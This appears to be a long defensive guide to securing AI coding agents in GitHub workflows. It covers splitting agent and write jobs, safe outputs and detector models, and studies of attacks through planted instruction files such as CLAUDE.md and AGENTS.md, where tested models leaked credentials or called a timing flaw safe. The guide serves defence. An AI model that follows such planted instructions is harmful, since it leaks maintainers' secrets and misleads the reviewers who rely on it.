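Only the attack in the last row still works, because the write job just checks that a label is permitted. Checking that the label is correct would require understanding the issue.

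A maintainer can correct a wrong label in seconds, so the harm depends on what else the project does with its labels. If a bot closes every issue labelled `question` after two weeks, a wrong label could cause it to close a real bug report. The list should leave out any labels that close issues or alert people, as well as those that start other workflows.

### Splitting the jobs without checking the answer

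Splitting the jobs is not enough if the second job carries out every request in the first job's answer. An outside contributor can't access the write token in that design, but their text influences the answer, which determines what the write job does with the token.

Of the 496 flaws that Wang and colleagues confirmed, 419 followed this pattern. Most of the 496 involved GitHub's AI Inference action, which gives the model no tools, so an ordinary script made the change.

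OpenAI's labeller already had two jobs. In the simplified version that Wang and colleagues print, the second job takes the issue number from the event and safely handles each label as a value. However, it doesn't check the labels against a list of allowed ones, so a misled agent could apply any label the repository has. OpenAI acknowledged the report. The flaw is mild, and some of the 419 cases have much worse ones.

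A GitHub template for summarising new issues ran the model and posted the summary in a single job, pasting the summary between single quotes in a shell command. An apostrophe in the summary would end the quoted text, and the shell would treat what followed as commands. GitHub fixed this by changing the command to use a variable that already held the summary.

These flaws are hard to see in a code review because the answer may pass from a step to a job, then to another job and into a variable before it reaches a command. TaintAWI maps each of these places as a point on a path. The path had more than five points in 254 of the 496 cases, and more than ten in 49.

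Wang and colleagues recommend checking the output against a strict allowlist or a typed schema, which defines the form an answer must take. The schema also has to list the permitted values, because one that only requires `labels` to be a list of text values would accept `safe-to-test`.

#### When one agent handles several issues

A nightly triage run can't take the issue number from the event, because the agent has to match labels to many issues. For this reason, Google's example triage workflow trusts the issue numbers the agent supplies.

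A small job without an agent can save the list of issue numbers before the agent starts, and the write job can reject changes to any issue that isn't on the list. But a malicious issue can still lead the agent to change the labels of other issues in its batch, unless the agent runs separately for each issue.

The Google example also used a GitHub function that replaces all of an issue's labels, so a misled agent could remove labels as well as add them. The write job should only add labels unless the project needs them removed.

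### Safe outputs in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub's agent product includes a ready-made version of this design, called safe outputs. The product entered technical preview in February 2026 and public preview in June. GitHub (2026) announced the public preview with safe outputs included. According to Rojas, the general release in October covers the Free, Team and Enterprise plans for every repository on github.com.

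Some details may still change. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), dated 1 October, is a working draft that allows for incompatible revisions. (MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools.)

The agent gets tools such as `add_labels`, but calling one changes nothing on GitHub. A small server running alongside the agent checks the request's format and adds the request to a file. When the agent finishes, the workflow saves this file as an artifact, which GitHub stores so other jobs can download it.

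A detection job then screens the requests with a second model. If they pass, the write jobs enforce the maintainer's limits, clean up the text and make the changes. GitHub's *Security Architecture* shows narrow permissions for each type of request. Adding a label takes `issues: write`, and opening a pull request takes `contents: write` and `pull-requests: write`.

The rules for the labeller would look like this:

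```yaml
safe-outputs:
  add-labels:
    allowed: [bug, question, feature, docs]
    max: 1
    max-labels: 2
```

According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, `max` limits how many times the agent can call the tool, and `max-labels` limits the labels in each call. The defaults are five calls and ten labels per call, so an agent could add up to 50 labels. If a call contains too many labels, GitHub rejects the whole call, whereas the hand-written example above keeps the first two.

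A project with hundreds of labels may find it impractical to list the permitted ones. It can instead block patterns such as `~*`, which matches labels that begin with a tilde. Projects often use these labels to start workflows. GitHub checks the blocked patterns first, so a label that matches both a blocked pattern and the permitted list stays blocked.

By default, the agent can label only the issue or pull request that triggered the run. Setting `target: "*"` lets the agent choose which one to label, which brings back the weakness in Google's example. A workflow that needs this setting can require the target to have a certain label or title prefix.

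#### What "safe" leaves out

The name "safe outputs" describes how the agent makes a request and gives little indication of how harmful the request could be. Depending on the configuration, they can publish text, start other workflows or merge a pull request, though GitHub marks merging as experimental.

One output type, `approve-workflow-run`, approves a run that GitHub is holding for a maintainer. If an agent that reads outsiders' text has this tool, a contributor may be able to write text that gets the agent to approve the contributor's own run. Probably no public project should enable it for such an agent.

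If a workflow leaves out the `safe-outputs` section, GitHub still lets the agent open one issue per run, unless the maintainer sets `create-issue: false`.

Maintainers can write custom jobs for requests that the built-in types don't cover. A custom job receives the agent's output in a file and has to check it itself. If the job passes that output to a command unchecked, it has the same flaw as the 419 cases. This is why InfoQ warns about custom jobs.

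#### Previewing and approving the writes

Staged mode shows the changes a workflow would make without making them. Running a new labeller this way for a week would give a maintainer a fair idea of how often it is wrong, but probably not of how it behaves under attack.

Rojas notes that a workflow can also require a reviewer's approval before any write job runs. In a hand-written workflow, a protected environment on the write job does the same thing. Approval is much quicker here because the reviewer reads a short request instead of the whole contribution. But the agent has already run by then, so the approval can't prevent a stolen key or an inflated bill.

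### What a second model can add

The detection job gives the second model the agent's requests, any code patch and the original prompt. The second model has no access to the live repository or to the first agent's machine, and its job can't write to the repository. It returns a pass or a fail, and a fail stops the workflow before it writes anything. The model looks for prompt injection attempts, leaked secrets and malicious code, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*.

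A model can notice problems that are hard to express as a rule. For example, a patch meant to fix a spelling mistake should not need to change how the project checks passwords. A fixed rule would miss that change unless somebody had thought to protect the file involved. A model may also spot a comment that politely directs readers to a fake login page.

But the second model, the detector, is open to the same kind of attack as the first. By default it uses the same AI engine with a different prompt, so wording that fools the agent has a fair chance of fooling the detector too. The outside contributor's text can reach the detector in the saved prompt or in something it led the agent to write.

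GitHub Next describes content filtering as a "cat-and-mouse game". Attackers rephrase their instructions, split them across several fields or surround them with harmless text. A stricter filter also blocks more legitimate work. A language model used as a filter detects rephrased instructions better than a list of forbidden words does, but any of its decisions can still be wrong.

Omissions are harder still. If an injected reviewer leaves out a security flaw, its review contains nothing suspicious for a detector to find.

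Ordinary scanners are useful additions because they make different mistakes from an AI model. GitHub's example configuration runs TruffleHog, which looks for credentials, and Semgrep, which looks for risky patterns in code. Neither follows instructions, so a stranger can't stop an alert by writing a prompt. But they miss anything their rules don't describe.

A second model is worth having as a detector for comments and code, where fixed rules are weak. It adds very little to a hand-built labeller that already has an allowlist, because the worst outcome there is a wrong label. It would also add a model charge to every run.

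### Pull requests from forks need two workflows

The two-job design works for issues because the `issues` event supplies the model's key. Fork runs on `pull_request` get neither the key nor a write token, so a maintainer who wants to avoid `pull_request_target` has to divide the task between two workflows:

1. A workflow on `pull_request` runs the contributor's tests without secrets and saves the results as an artifact.
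2. When that workflow finishes, the `workflow_run` event starts a second one, using the project's own workflow file. Its agent job has the model's key and a read-only token, and its write job posts the result.

The contributor's code runs only in the first workflow, where there is little to steal. The second workflow still needs two jobs, because with only one, the agent would read the contributor's material in a job that holds a write token.

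The artifact is the weak point because its contents can come from a fork, so GitHub tells maintainers to treat artifacts from other workflows as untrusted data in a `workflow_run` workflow. The first workflow runs the contributor's version of the workflow file, so the contributor can replace the step that creates the artifact and upload anything under the expected name. A passing result from the first workflow is also weak evidence, because the contributor could have deleted the tests.

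The second workflow should therefore get as much as it can from GitHub itself:

| What the second workflow needs | Where to get it | The risk of using the artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Which pull request to comment on | The commit and source repository that GitHub records in the event | The comment could land on someone else's pull request |
| The proposed change | GitHub's API, at that commit | The contributor could leave out the harmful part |
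| Test results | The artifact, as only the first run has them | The contributor could report a pass for a test that failed |

Test results have no better source, so the write job should present them as unverified and never use them to approve or merge anything.

The second workflow should also unpack the artifact into an empty folder, away from the project's own files. Otherwise a file from the fork could replace a script that a later step runs. The workflow should never run any of the downloaded files.

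If the agent only needs to read the change, the second workflow can fetch it from GitHub instead of using the artifact. This guarantees that the agent sees the real proposal, but an outside contributor still wrote it, and it can contain instructions aimed at the agent.

Agentic Workflows doesn't remove this work. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* explains that `pull_request` workflows in Agentic Workflows block all forks by default. They detect forks by comparing the repositories' ID numbers, so renaming a repository doesn't affect the check. A maintainer can explicitly allow particular forks or all of them.

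### Comments, where no list of valid answers exists

A write job can check a label against a list of allowed labels, but it can't check a free-text comment that way. An agent hijacked by prompt injection could write a comment that contains a stolen key, links to a harmful site or tells a newcomer to run a dangerous command.

Rules can still limit the agent's comments. With safe outputs, the agent can post one comment by default, on the issue or pull request that started the run. GitHub removes hidden HTML comments from the text and accepts at most 50 links, a high limit for a reply to a bug report. It filters out links to sites that the maintainer hasn't allowed. It also disables most @mentions so the agent can't notify hundreds of people, but the agent can still mention the author of the issue or pull request.

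The specification acknowledges that an agent may stay within every limit and still write something that looks legitimate but is inappropriate. A calm, well-written comment that calls a serious flaw harmless, for example, would pass all of these checks.

The best way out is often to avoid free text. Many triage comments only ask for missing information, so the agent could return a short list of codes:

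```json
{"missing": ["version", "steps"]}
```

The write job would then build the comment from sentences the maintainer wrote in advance, such as "Please tell us which version you are using." A hostile issue could cause the job to post the wrong sentences, but not new ones. The comments would be more repetitive and couldn't explain why two bugs might be related, but for most projects the added security seems worth it.

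Code review doesn't fit this approach as well, because useful criticism depends on the details. The agent can still return part of its review in structured form, with a file name, a line number and a category from a fixed list. The write job can then confirm that the line is part of the proposed change. The explanation has to be free text, so the comment should say that an AI agent wrote it and shouldn't count as an approval.

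### Code patches

A patch is the riskiest thing an agent can return, since the project may eventually run it. Like a comment, a patch can't be checked against a list of valid values, and a harmful change may be only a few characters long. The agent job can save its patch as an artifact, and the write job can apply it to a clean copy of the project and push the result to a new branch.

The write job must not build or test the patched code. Doing so would run that code in a job that holds a `contents: write` token, which the split is meant to prevent.

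#### Limiting which files a patch may change

A path limit rejects patches that touch anything outside chosen folders. For an agent that updates documentation, the write job could run:

```bash
git apply --index agent.patch
if git diff --cached --no-renames --name-only | grep -qv '^docs/'; then
  echo "The patch changes files outside docs/"
  exit 1
fi
```

The `--no-renames` option matters because moving a file into `docs/` also deletes it from its old location, and the check should cover that deletion. The script rejects the whole patch if any file is outside the permitted paths, because applying only the permitted part could leave a partial change that is broken or even unsafe.

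For an agent that fixes bugs, the permitted folders have to include the source code, so the limit is much weaker. It should still exclude workflow files, build scripts, dependency lists and any file that an agent loads as guidance. These files can affect what runs on the project's machines or how the next agent behaves, and most bug fixes don't need to change them. When a fix needs a new dependency, a person has to add it.

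Path limits don't check the contents of a permitted file. A documentation page with a hidden script, like the one in Microsoft's case, could pass a limit that only allows changes in `docs/`.

#### Draft pull requests and human merges

The safest place to send a patch is a draft pull request. GitHub won't merge a draft until someone marks it as ready, so an automatic merge rule can't accept it straight away. Branch protection should then require a person to approve the change. If workflows can't open pull requests, a maintainer opens the draft from the pushed branch.

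A less obvious problem is that the patch can end up with more access than if a stranger had submitted it from a fork. `pull_request` tests run without secrets when the code comes from a fork. But if the stranger opens an issue that leads an agent to write the same code, the patch goes onto a branch in the project's own repository. Once somebody opens a pull request from that branch, its tests can run with secrets.

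A maintainer should therefore read the patch before opening the pull request, not just before merging it. If the write job opens the draft itself, any tests that need secrets should wait behind a protected environment. A project could also have a bot propose the change from a fork, so that the usual restrictions on forks apply. This requires a credential other than the GITHUB_TOKEN.

Limiting patch size helps the reviewer. A person can check a 40-line patch properly but will probably skim one of 2,000 lines, so an attacker would prefer the longer one. A write job that rejects patches over a few hundred lines will also reject some legitimate work, mostly large mechanical edits that a conventional tool could make anyway.

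### What the split costs

Separating the jobs adds little overhead for a labeller. The label appears slightly later because a second runner has to start, and the maintainer has about 20 more lines to look after. Each new type of change needs its own rules, which is tedious but forces someone to decide what the agent may do.

With safe outputs, GitHub maintains most of this code, but the detection model costs extra. Rojas reports a default cap of $10 per run. A hundred malicious issues could cost up to $1,000, so a public project should set a much lower cap for a small job like labelling.

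The bigger loss is that the agent can no longer respond to the results of its own writes. An agent with a write token can open an issue and then cite its number in a comment, or push a fix, see the tests fail and try again. With a separate write job, the agent's changes don't reach GitHub until it has finished.

Safe outputs partly supports requests that depend on earlier ones. The agent can give a planned issue a temporary ID and use it in later requests, and GitHub fills in the real number once the issue exists. The agent can also make one request conditional on another, such as posting a comment only if an update succeeds. However, GitHub doesn't undo earlier changes when a later one fails. The agent's tools confirm only that GitHub has recorded a request, so the agent's final message may describe a change that the write job later rejects.

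When the jobs are separated, the agent can't react to the results of its changes. If a fix has to pass tests on several operating systems, a maintainer can start a new agent run with the test results from the previous attempt. Three attempts then take three runs, possibly spread over an afternoon, while an agent with write access might have finished in half an hour. The delay is usually worth it for work that begins with an outside contributor's issue, because every attempt goes through the same checks before it reaches the repository.

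## How can a contributor's files be kept from instructing the agent?

A write job can limit what an agent's answer does, but a contributor may still have shaped that answer by supplying the agent's instructions. Coding agents look for an instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` or `GEMINI.md`, in the copy of the repository on the runner, and load it as guidance from the project's owner. If the workflow has checked out the contributor's version of the project, the contributor can add or rewrite that file to tell the agent how to review their pull request.

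Projects have good reasons to use these files. Anthropic suggests putting code style and review criteria in `CLAUDE.md`. OpenAI lets its Codex reviewer apply rules from `AGENTS.md` and cite them in its findings. One rule in Codex's own repository protects an internal notification that OpenAI marks as experimental but already uses in a cloud product. Without the rule, a reviewer might see the word "experimental" and allow a change that breaks the notification.

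According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), an agent adds `AGENTS.md` to its prompt at the start of a session and keeps it there throughout. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces the prompt of Codex CLI 0.147.0, OpenAI's command-line agent, which tells the model that it "must obey" any `AGENTS.md` covering a file it changes. If two such files conflict, the one deeper in the folder tree takes precedence, and direct instructions in the prompt override both. These rules apply regardless of who wrote the file.

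### The same instruction by two routes

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test attacks on real workflows. For each run, it creates a public GitHub repository, adds a workflow with its secrets, plants the attack and triggers the event that starts the workflow. When the workflow finishes, GitInject checks the outcome and deletes the repository. The researchers tried eleven attacks on workflows that use agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and ran each case five times.

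Real runs matter because an attack's result can depend on small details of the machine, such as a credential left by the checkout step. In a comparison of GitInject with three simulators, the attack worked on GitHub in 14 of 69 combinations of attack, model and task. AgentDojo, the best of the simulators, wrongly predicted that ten of the 14 would fail, and the other two simulators missed all 14.

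For the central comparison, the researchers put the same instruction in either the pull request's description or an instruction file. They used two attacks:

- **Credential theft:** the instruction told the agent to find a credential on the runner and include it in its review. GitInject checked for the theft through GitHub's API.
- **A manipulated review:** the pull request contained a security flaw, and the instruction told the reviewer that another team handled that kind of code. A language model judged whether the review had missed the flaw, and the researchers checked every reported verdict by hand.

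The flaw was an ordinary equality test between two secret values. Such a test can take slightly longer when more of a guess is right, which helps an attacker find the secret. Claude reported the flaw without a `CLAUDE.md`, but when the pull request included the hostile `CLAUDE.md`, it wrote that the comparison was handled appropriately and raised only non-security points.

The table gives the number of attacks that worked out of the number tried. The middle column also includes some attacks through issues.

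| Model | Issue or pull request description | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

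Seven of the nine models followed the instructions in both hostile files. Four of those seven had refused every instruction that arrived through an issue or description, so a model's good record against ordinary prompt injection is weak evidence that it will resist instructions in files.

Those seven models give 14 direct comparisons, two for each model. In ten, the instruction worked when it was in the file but not when it was in the description. In the other four, it worked in both places. In a test with Google's API key, all three Gemini models refused to retrieve the key in all five runs when the request was in the description, but retrieved it in all five when the request was in `GEMINI.md`.

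#### Other platforms, other wordings and the small number of runs

The researchers repeated both Claude attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face. On both platforms, the instruction file worked in all five runs of each attack. The description failed every time on GitLab, as it had on GitHub, but on Hugging Face it led to credential theft in all five runs and a manipulated review in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate a contributor's text from the owner's configuration, but they didn't test this. They wrote both workflows themselves, so the results don't cover GitLab's own AI product.

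To check whether the attacks depended on exact wording, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 write ten paraphrases of each attack for each route, then ran each paraphrase once against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 paraphrases delivered through the file worked, and all 20 delivered through the description failed.

Five runs give only a rough estimate of how often an attack works. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 56.6% to 100% for an attack that worked all five times, and 0% to 43.4% for one that never worked. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the file attacks, but they could therefore still follow instructions in one of these files fairly often. The paraphrases are further evidence that the file attacks work on Sonnet 4.5, but they provide no evidence about the other two models.

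### Would this work from a stranger's fork?

Isbarov and colleagues assume that the attacker is an outsider who opens a pull request from a fork. However, their Claude and Codex workflows started on `pull_request`, and GitHub doesn't pass the model's API key to those runs when the pull request comes from a fork. They don't explain how their runs got the key. Perhaps the test pull requests came from branches inside the temporary repositories.

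The tested configuration used Google's workflow with its trigger changed from the default, `pull_request`, to `pull_request_target`, so that runs on pull requests from forks would have access to secrets. Google documents this option with a security warning. Since the test, GitHub has made `actions/checkout` refuse to copy a fork's code on that event, so the same configuration would probably fail today unless the maintainer overrode the refusal.

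Whether an attack works can depend on which account opens the pull request. In another GitInject test, a hostile error message led Claude to move a release tag in all five runs when the repository owner's account opened the pull request. The workflow never started for a pull request from an outsider's fork, because GitHub left out a field that the workflow's condition checked. GitInject excludes that attack from its results.

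The tests are good evidence of what an agent does with a hostile instruction file once it is running with a key, but they don't show that a stranger could attack the Claude or Codex workflow in its default configuration. Such an attack is more realistic when a maintainer switches the reviewer to an event that supplies secrets, or when a maintainer requests a review in a comment and the workflow then fetches the fork's files.

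### Do newer models resist?

AI companies have released several stronger models since these tests, and the published results against prompt injection are mostly encouraging. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, cites the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Fable 5 and reports that adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against that model, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

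OpenAI's August figures for GPT-5.6 are higher, though the companies used different tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports success rates of 2.94% to 3.77%, depending on the version, for indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material the agent processes. At a 3% success rate, 25 independent attempts would have about a 53% chance of succeeding at least once.

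These figures probably don't measure attacks through instruction files. OpenAI counts an attack as indirect when the malicious text reaches the model through a tool, but Codex CLI puts the main `AGENTS.md` into the developer message, which the model treats as more authoritative than tool output. TechRepublic lists code repositories as a possible source of malicious text, but a hostile comment in a source file is a different test from a hostile `AGENTS.md`. The Fable 5 figure covers coding attacks in general, with no separate result for instruction files. It is unconfirmed whether later models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from September, resist attacks through these files.

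A newer model may not solve the problem. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 didn't follow the instructions in either file, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model tested, followed both. Isbarov and colleagues point out that once the agent's software has loaded the file, the model can't distinguish the owner's instructions from a stranger's. It can only judge whether they look suspicious.

### Controlling which files the agent loads

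A maintainer can control the files themselves or limit what the agent can do after reading them:

| Control | What it stops | What still gets through | What the project loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load instruction files only from the default branch | New or altered guidance in the pull request | Files the control doesn't cover, and bad guidance that someone merged earlier | Very little |
| Delete instruction files from the checkout | The files on the maintainer's list | Other types of configuration | The owner's guidance, and some documentation review |
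| Check out the default branch and supply the change as a diff | Automatic loading of the contributor's files | Instructions that the agent reads as part of the diff | Tests and other tools that need the changed files in place |
| Remove the agent's shell | Theft through shell commands | A manipulated review | Tasks that need to run code |

Loading instruction files from the default branch is the most attractive of these options because the agent still receives the owner's guidance. An outsider's edits to that guidance take effect only after a maintainer merges them. The drawback is that the agent uses the project's old conventions to review a pull request that changes them. This seems acceptable, since a person should review that change anyway.

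#### What vendors have fixed

Isbarov and colleagues reported their findings to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before releasing the attacks. They expect some results to change as the vendors respond, and the fixes so far differ considerably.

Claude Code Action now restores several files before Claude starts. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, version 1.0.74 takes the `.claude/` folder and `.mcp.json` from the pull request's base branch, the branch the contributor wants to change. The base branch is usually the default branch, but a contributor can choose an older one, so a project should remove bad instructions from old branches too.

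By April 2026, the action already restored the top-level `CLAUDE.md`, so the attack in GitInject may no longer work on a current version. It didn't restore `CLAUDE.md` files in subfolders. In April, mahangu (2026) proposed restoring those too, but the proposal was still open in May and its current status is unconfirmed. Until a maintainer has checked this, it is safest to assume that a pull request can still supply a `CLAUDE.md` in a subfolder.

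According to OSV, workflows using the general `v1` tag received the 1.0.74 fix automatically. Workflows pinned to an older exact version need a manual update.

**Gemini CLI** used to trust the project folder automatically when it ran without a person present. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) rates the resulting flaw 10.0, the maximum severity score, because malicious settings in the `.gemini/` folder could run code. Since version 0.39.1, the workflow has to mark the project folder as trusted before Gemini CLI loads the folder's configuration.

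The advisory discusses settings and environment variables, so it is unclear whether the fix also stops a hostile `GEMINI.md`. Workflows that rely on project settings may not work properly after the update. The quickest repair is to set `GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE` to `true`, but this restores trust in the workspace without making a contributor's files safer. Google tells maintainers to harden workflows that handle untrusted input before setting it.

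**Codex** seems to have changed least. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* gives a sample reviewer that checks out the merge commit, which includes the contributor's files. In May, its security checklist warned about hidden text in pull requests but not about `AGENTS.md`. Backslash Security, a software security company, says its own `AGENTS.md` attack on Codex no longer works but that the underlying trust problem remains.

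A pull request could also rewrite the reviewer's main prompt in OpenAI's sample, because the workflow checks out the contributor's version of the code before reading the prompt from `.github/codex/prompts/review.md`. This would become serious if a maintainer moved the workflow from `pull_request` to an event with more privileges. Putting the prompt directly in the workflow file avoids this on events that take that file from the default branch.

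### Why deleting Markdown files isn't enough

The three best-known instruction files are written in Markdown, so Isbarov and colleagues tested a workflow that deleted every `.md` file before the agent started. This stopped the attacks through instruction files, but agents also read configuration from other types of file.

Filtering out a contributor's Markdown files would not have stopped an attack through the flaw in Claude Code Action. The action automatically started every program listed in `.mcp.json`, a file that gives an agent extra tools. An attacker could add a malicious entry to that file in a pull request and run code on the runner without having to persuade the model of anything.

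The list of files also keeps growing. Gemini CLI can load custom commands from TOML configuration files, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test these as attack routes, but they warn that a filter that covers every relevant file today may miss one that the next version loads.

Skills are reusable instructions for Claude that can also change its permissions. Anthropic explains that when a workflow runs a skill, Claude can use the tools that the skill file grants. If the skill comes from a contributor's checkout, the contributor may be able to choose those tools. Restoring `.claude/` from the base branch prevents this for skills in that folder.

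If a workflow filters its files and then installs the project's dependencies, one of them could add a new instruction file. NVIDIA's AI security team showed that a malicious dependency could introduce `AGENTS.md` instructions to Codex. An attacker who can do this is already running code, so this is partly an ordinary supply-chain problem. A maintainer can avoid it by not installing a contributor's dependencies in the agent job.

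Scanning for text that addresses an AI agent is also unreliable, because a filter that blocked all such text would block useful notes too. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected hidden examples from GitHub. Some were hostile, such as a fake internal task with instructions for Claude Code not to show it to the user. But a pull request in the OpenHands project contained a hidden note asking agents not to edit a section meant for people.

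Removing all Markdown also hides documentation from the agent, so it can't spot when a pull request changes how a command works but leaves the README out of date. Removing all Markdown would also delete the prompt file in OpenAI's sample. A filter that removes only known agent files and folders does less damage, but it needs regular updates.

Some projects may prefer to skip the AI review whenever a pull request changes an instruction file. To do so, the workflow has to check the complete list of changed files. GitHub's `paths-ignore` setting doesn't work for this because it skips a workflow only when every changed file matches an ignored path. An attacker could still trigger the review by also changing one ordinary source file.

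### Giving the agent a diff

A diff shows the lines that a pull request adds and removes. The workflow can check out the default branch, save the proposed change as a diff and ask the agent to review it:

```yaml
- uses: actions/checkout@v7
  with:
    ref: ${{ github.event.repository.default_branch }}
    persist-credentials: false

- env:
    GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
    REPO: ${{ github.repository }}
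    BASE: ${{ github.event.pull_request.base.sha }}
    HEAD: ${{ github.event.pull_request.head.sha }}
  run: |
    gh api -H "Accept: application/vnd.github.diff" \
      "repos/$REPO/compare/$BASE...$HEAD" > change.diff
```

The agent can still read the rest of the project, including the owner's instruction files. If the pull request adds a `CLAUDE.md`, its text appears in `change.diff`, so the agent's software should not load it as instructions. The commit identifiers specify the exact version under review, though a workflow triggered by a comment command has to look them up first.

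The text can still do harm because the agent reads the hostile instruction, though as ordinary material from a contributor. GitInject's paired tests suggest that most models resist such instructions much better when they are presented this way, but those tests used descriptions, not diffs.

Some agent actions fetch the pull request's branch themselves, as Claude Code Action did in the `.mcp.json` case. A careful checkout step achieves little if the action then replaces the files. To check for this, the maintainer should open a test pull request whose instruction file contains a harmless instruction, such as to use a particular greeting, and see whether the agent follows it.

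With only a diff, the agent can't run the changed code or use tools that need complete files. Large changes are also harder to follow because the diff omits parts of each file. For most reviews this is a modest loss because the project's ordinary tests still run elsewhere.

### What tool restrictions can and can't protect

Tool restrictions assume that some hostile text will get through. In GitInject, taking away the agent's shell stopped the credential thefts through commands, even when the agent had loaded the hostile file. Agents don't all start with the same tools:

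- **Claude Code Action** gives Claude no shell or access to GitHub's API for a plain-text prompt unless the maintainer grants it.
- **Codex Action** has a read-only mode that blocks file changes and network access, but OpenAI warns maintainers not to rely on it alone to protect secrets.
- **Gemini CLI** can limit the agent to particular commands. Before version 0.39.1, however, it ignored those limits in `--yolo` mode, which lets the agent act without asking for confirmation.

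Even a short list of harmless-looking commands may allow too much. The Gemini workflow in GitInject was set up to allow five commands for reading, searching and printing text, and a text search was enough to find a token. An agent that can write files could also leave a malicious script for a later step to run, which is one reason to make the agent the last step in its job.

An agent that comments on code can often work without a shell, but one that has to reproduce a bug or run tests can't. In GitInject, one of the five ordinary review tasks failed without a shell. If the agent needs test results, a project can run the tests in another job and give it the output.

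Restricting the agent's tools cannot protect the review's verdict, because a manipulated agent can leave out a flaw without using any tool. Controlling where the agent's guidance comes from removes the strongest known way to manipulate the review, but the proposed change can still mislead the agent. A person should therefore read security-sensitive changes even when the agent finds nothing wrong.

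## What do disposable runners and outbound network filters add?

If a stranger's text misleads an agent that needs a shell, the damage depends partly on what earlier jobs left on the machine, which files and programs the agent can reach, and which internet addresses it can contact. Each needs its own boundary, because a machine that GitHub destroys after one job can still send a stolen key anywhere before the job ends.

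### Between one run and the next

GitHub provides a new machine for every job. A project can instead register its own computer as a self-hosted runner, usually for special hardware, access to private systems or a lower bill. By default, that same computer runs one job after another.

| Runner | What survives a job | What it can reach on the owner's network | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub-hosted | Nothing on the machine, though caches and artifacts stay on GitHub | Nothing, unless the owner connects it to a private network | GitHub |
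| Persistent self-hosted | Files, installed programs, saved logins and sometimes running processes | Whatever the owner's network allows | The project |
| Ephemeral self-hosted | Nothing, if the owner really wipes the machine | Whatever the owner's network allows | The project, which also has to automate the replacement |

OWASP advises public projects to avoid self-hosted runners because they can hold cached credentials, reach internal networks and give an attacker lasting access. For example, an agent could follow a stranger's instructions and change a build tool's settings file on the runner. If the same machine later builds a release, it will use those settings in a job that holds the key for publishing packages. Giving the agent a read-only token would not prevent this.

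GitHub warns that jobs can also interfere with each other more directly. One job can write files to a shared folder that a later job processes, or use the Docker socket, through which programs control Docker containers, to run commands inside other containers on the machine.

Reusing a machine can also let one misled AI agent affect later ones, because several coding agents load a personal instruction file from the user's home folder as well as the project's own. The misled agent could write such a file, and later agents would load it even if the workflow takes the project's instruction files only from the default branch.

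An ephemeral runner avoids all this if the owner sets it up properly. In ephemeral mode, GitHub's runner software accepts one job and then removes its registration, but it doesn't wipe the disk. The owner's automation has to wipe it, or destroy the machine and start another. In February 2026 GitHub offered a preview of its Runner Scale Set Client, which helps owners start and stop runners on demand without Kubernetes, a complicated system for managing containers, but a volunteer project would still have a lot to maintain.

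Destroying the machine also doesn't limit what the agent can reach during the job. A runner inside a company's network may be able to reach databases, test servers and administration pages, some of which trust any computer on the network. Microsoft's *Designing GitHub Actions Runners on Private AKS* notes that this access makes the runner environment part of the security boundary. GitHub therefore tells owners of self-hosted runners used for `pull_request_target` both to restrict access to internal resources and not to reuse the environment between runs. The same advice makes sense for agents triggered by issues or comments.

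Most public projects should run these workflows on GitHub's machines. A project that has to reuse its own machines should at least keep the agent off any that build releases.

#### A cache can connect disposable machines

A new machine has none of the project's dependencies, so many workflows save time by keeping them in GitHub's cache. A job saves a folder under a name called a key, and later jobs with a matching key restore the folder to their own machines.

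According to GitHub's *cache action usage*, a run can restore caches from its own branch and from the default branch, so a cache on the default branch can reach almost every workflow in the repository. A `pull_request` run saves its cache in a separate area that only re-runs of the same pull request can use, so it can't affect the project's release through the cache.

GitHub doesn't sign or verify what a cache contains. If a job caches a folder containing a tampered program, a later job may restore the program and run it with much more valuable credentials. GitHub deletes caches that no job has used for more than seven days, but a nightly build that restores a poisoned cache keeps it from expiring.

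Read-only permissions on the GITHUB_TOKEN didn't prevent this, because GitHub issues a separate token for the cache. Houwing recounts that in 2024 Adnan Khan showed how a workflow with a read-only token and no secrets could poison the cache and use it to attack release workflows. In December of that year, attackers used a malicious branch name to break into a workflow at Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library, and poisoned the cache. The release workflow restored that cache and built two releases containing a cryptocurrency miner. The attackers then uploaded two more with a publishing token that nobody had revoked.

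GitHub closed most of this route on 26 June 2026. A run now gets a read-only cache token if it uses the default branch's cache and people other than collaborators can trigger its event, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). Only seven events can still write to that cache: `push`, `schedule`, `workflow_dispatch`, `repository_dispatch`, `delete`, `registry_package` and `page_build`. The restriction therefore covers `issue_comment`, `workflow_run` and `issues` as well as `pull_request_target`.

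If a restricted job tries to save a cache, GitHub logs a warning and the job continues. The project's jobs run somewhat slower unless another workflow, such as one that runs on every push to the default branch, keeps the cache up to date.

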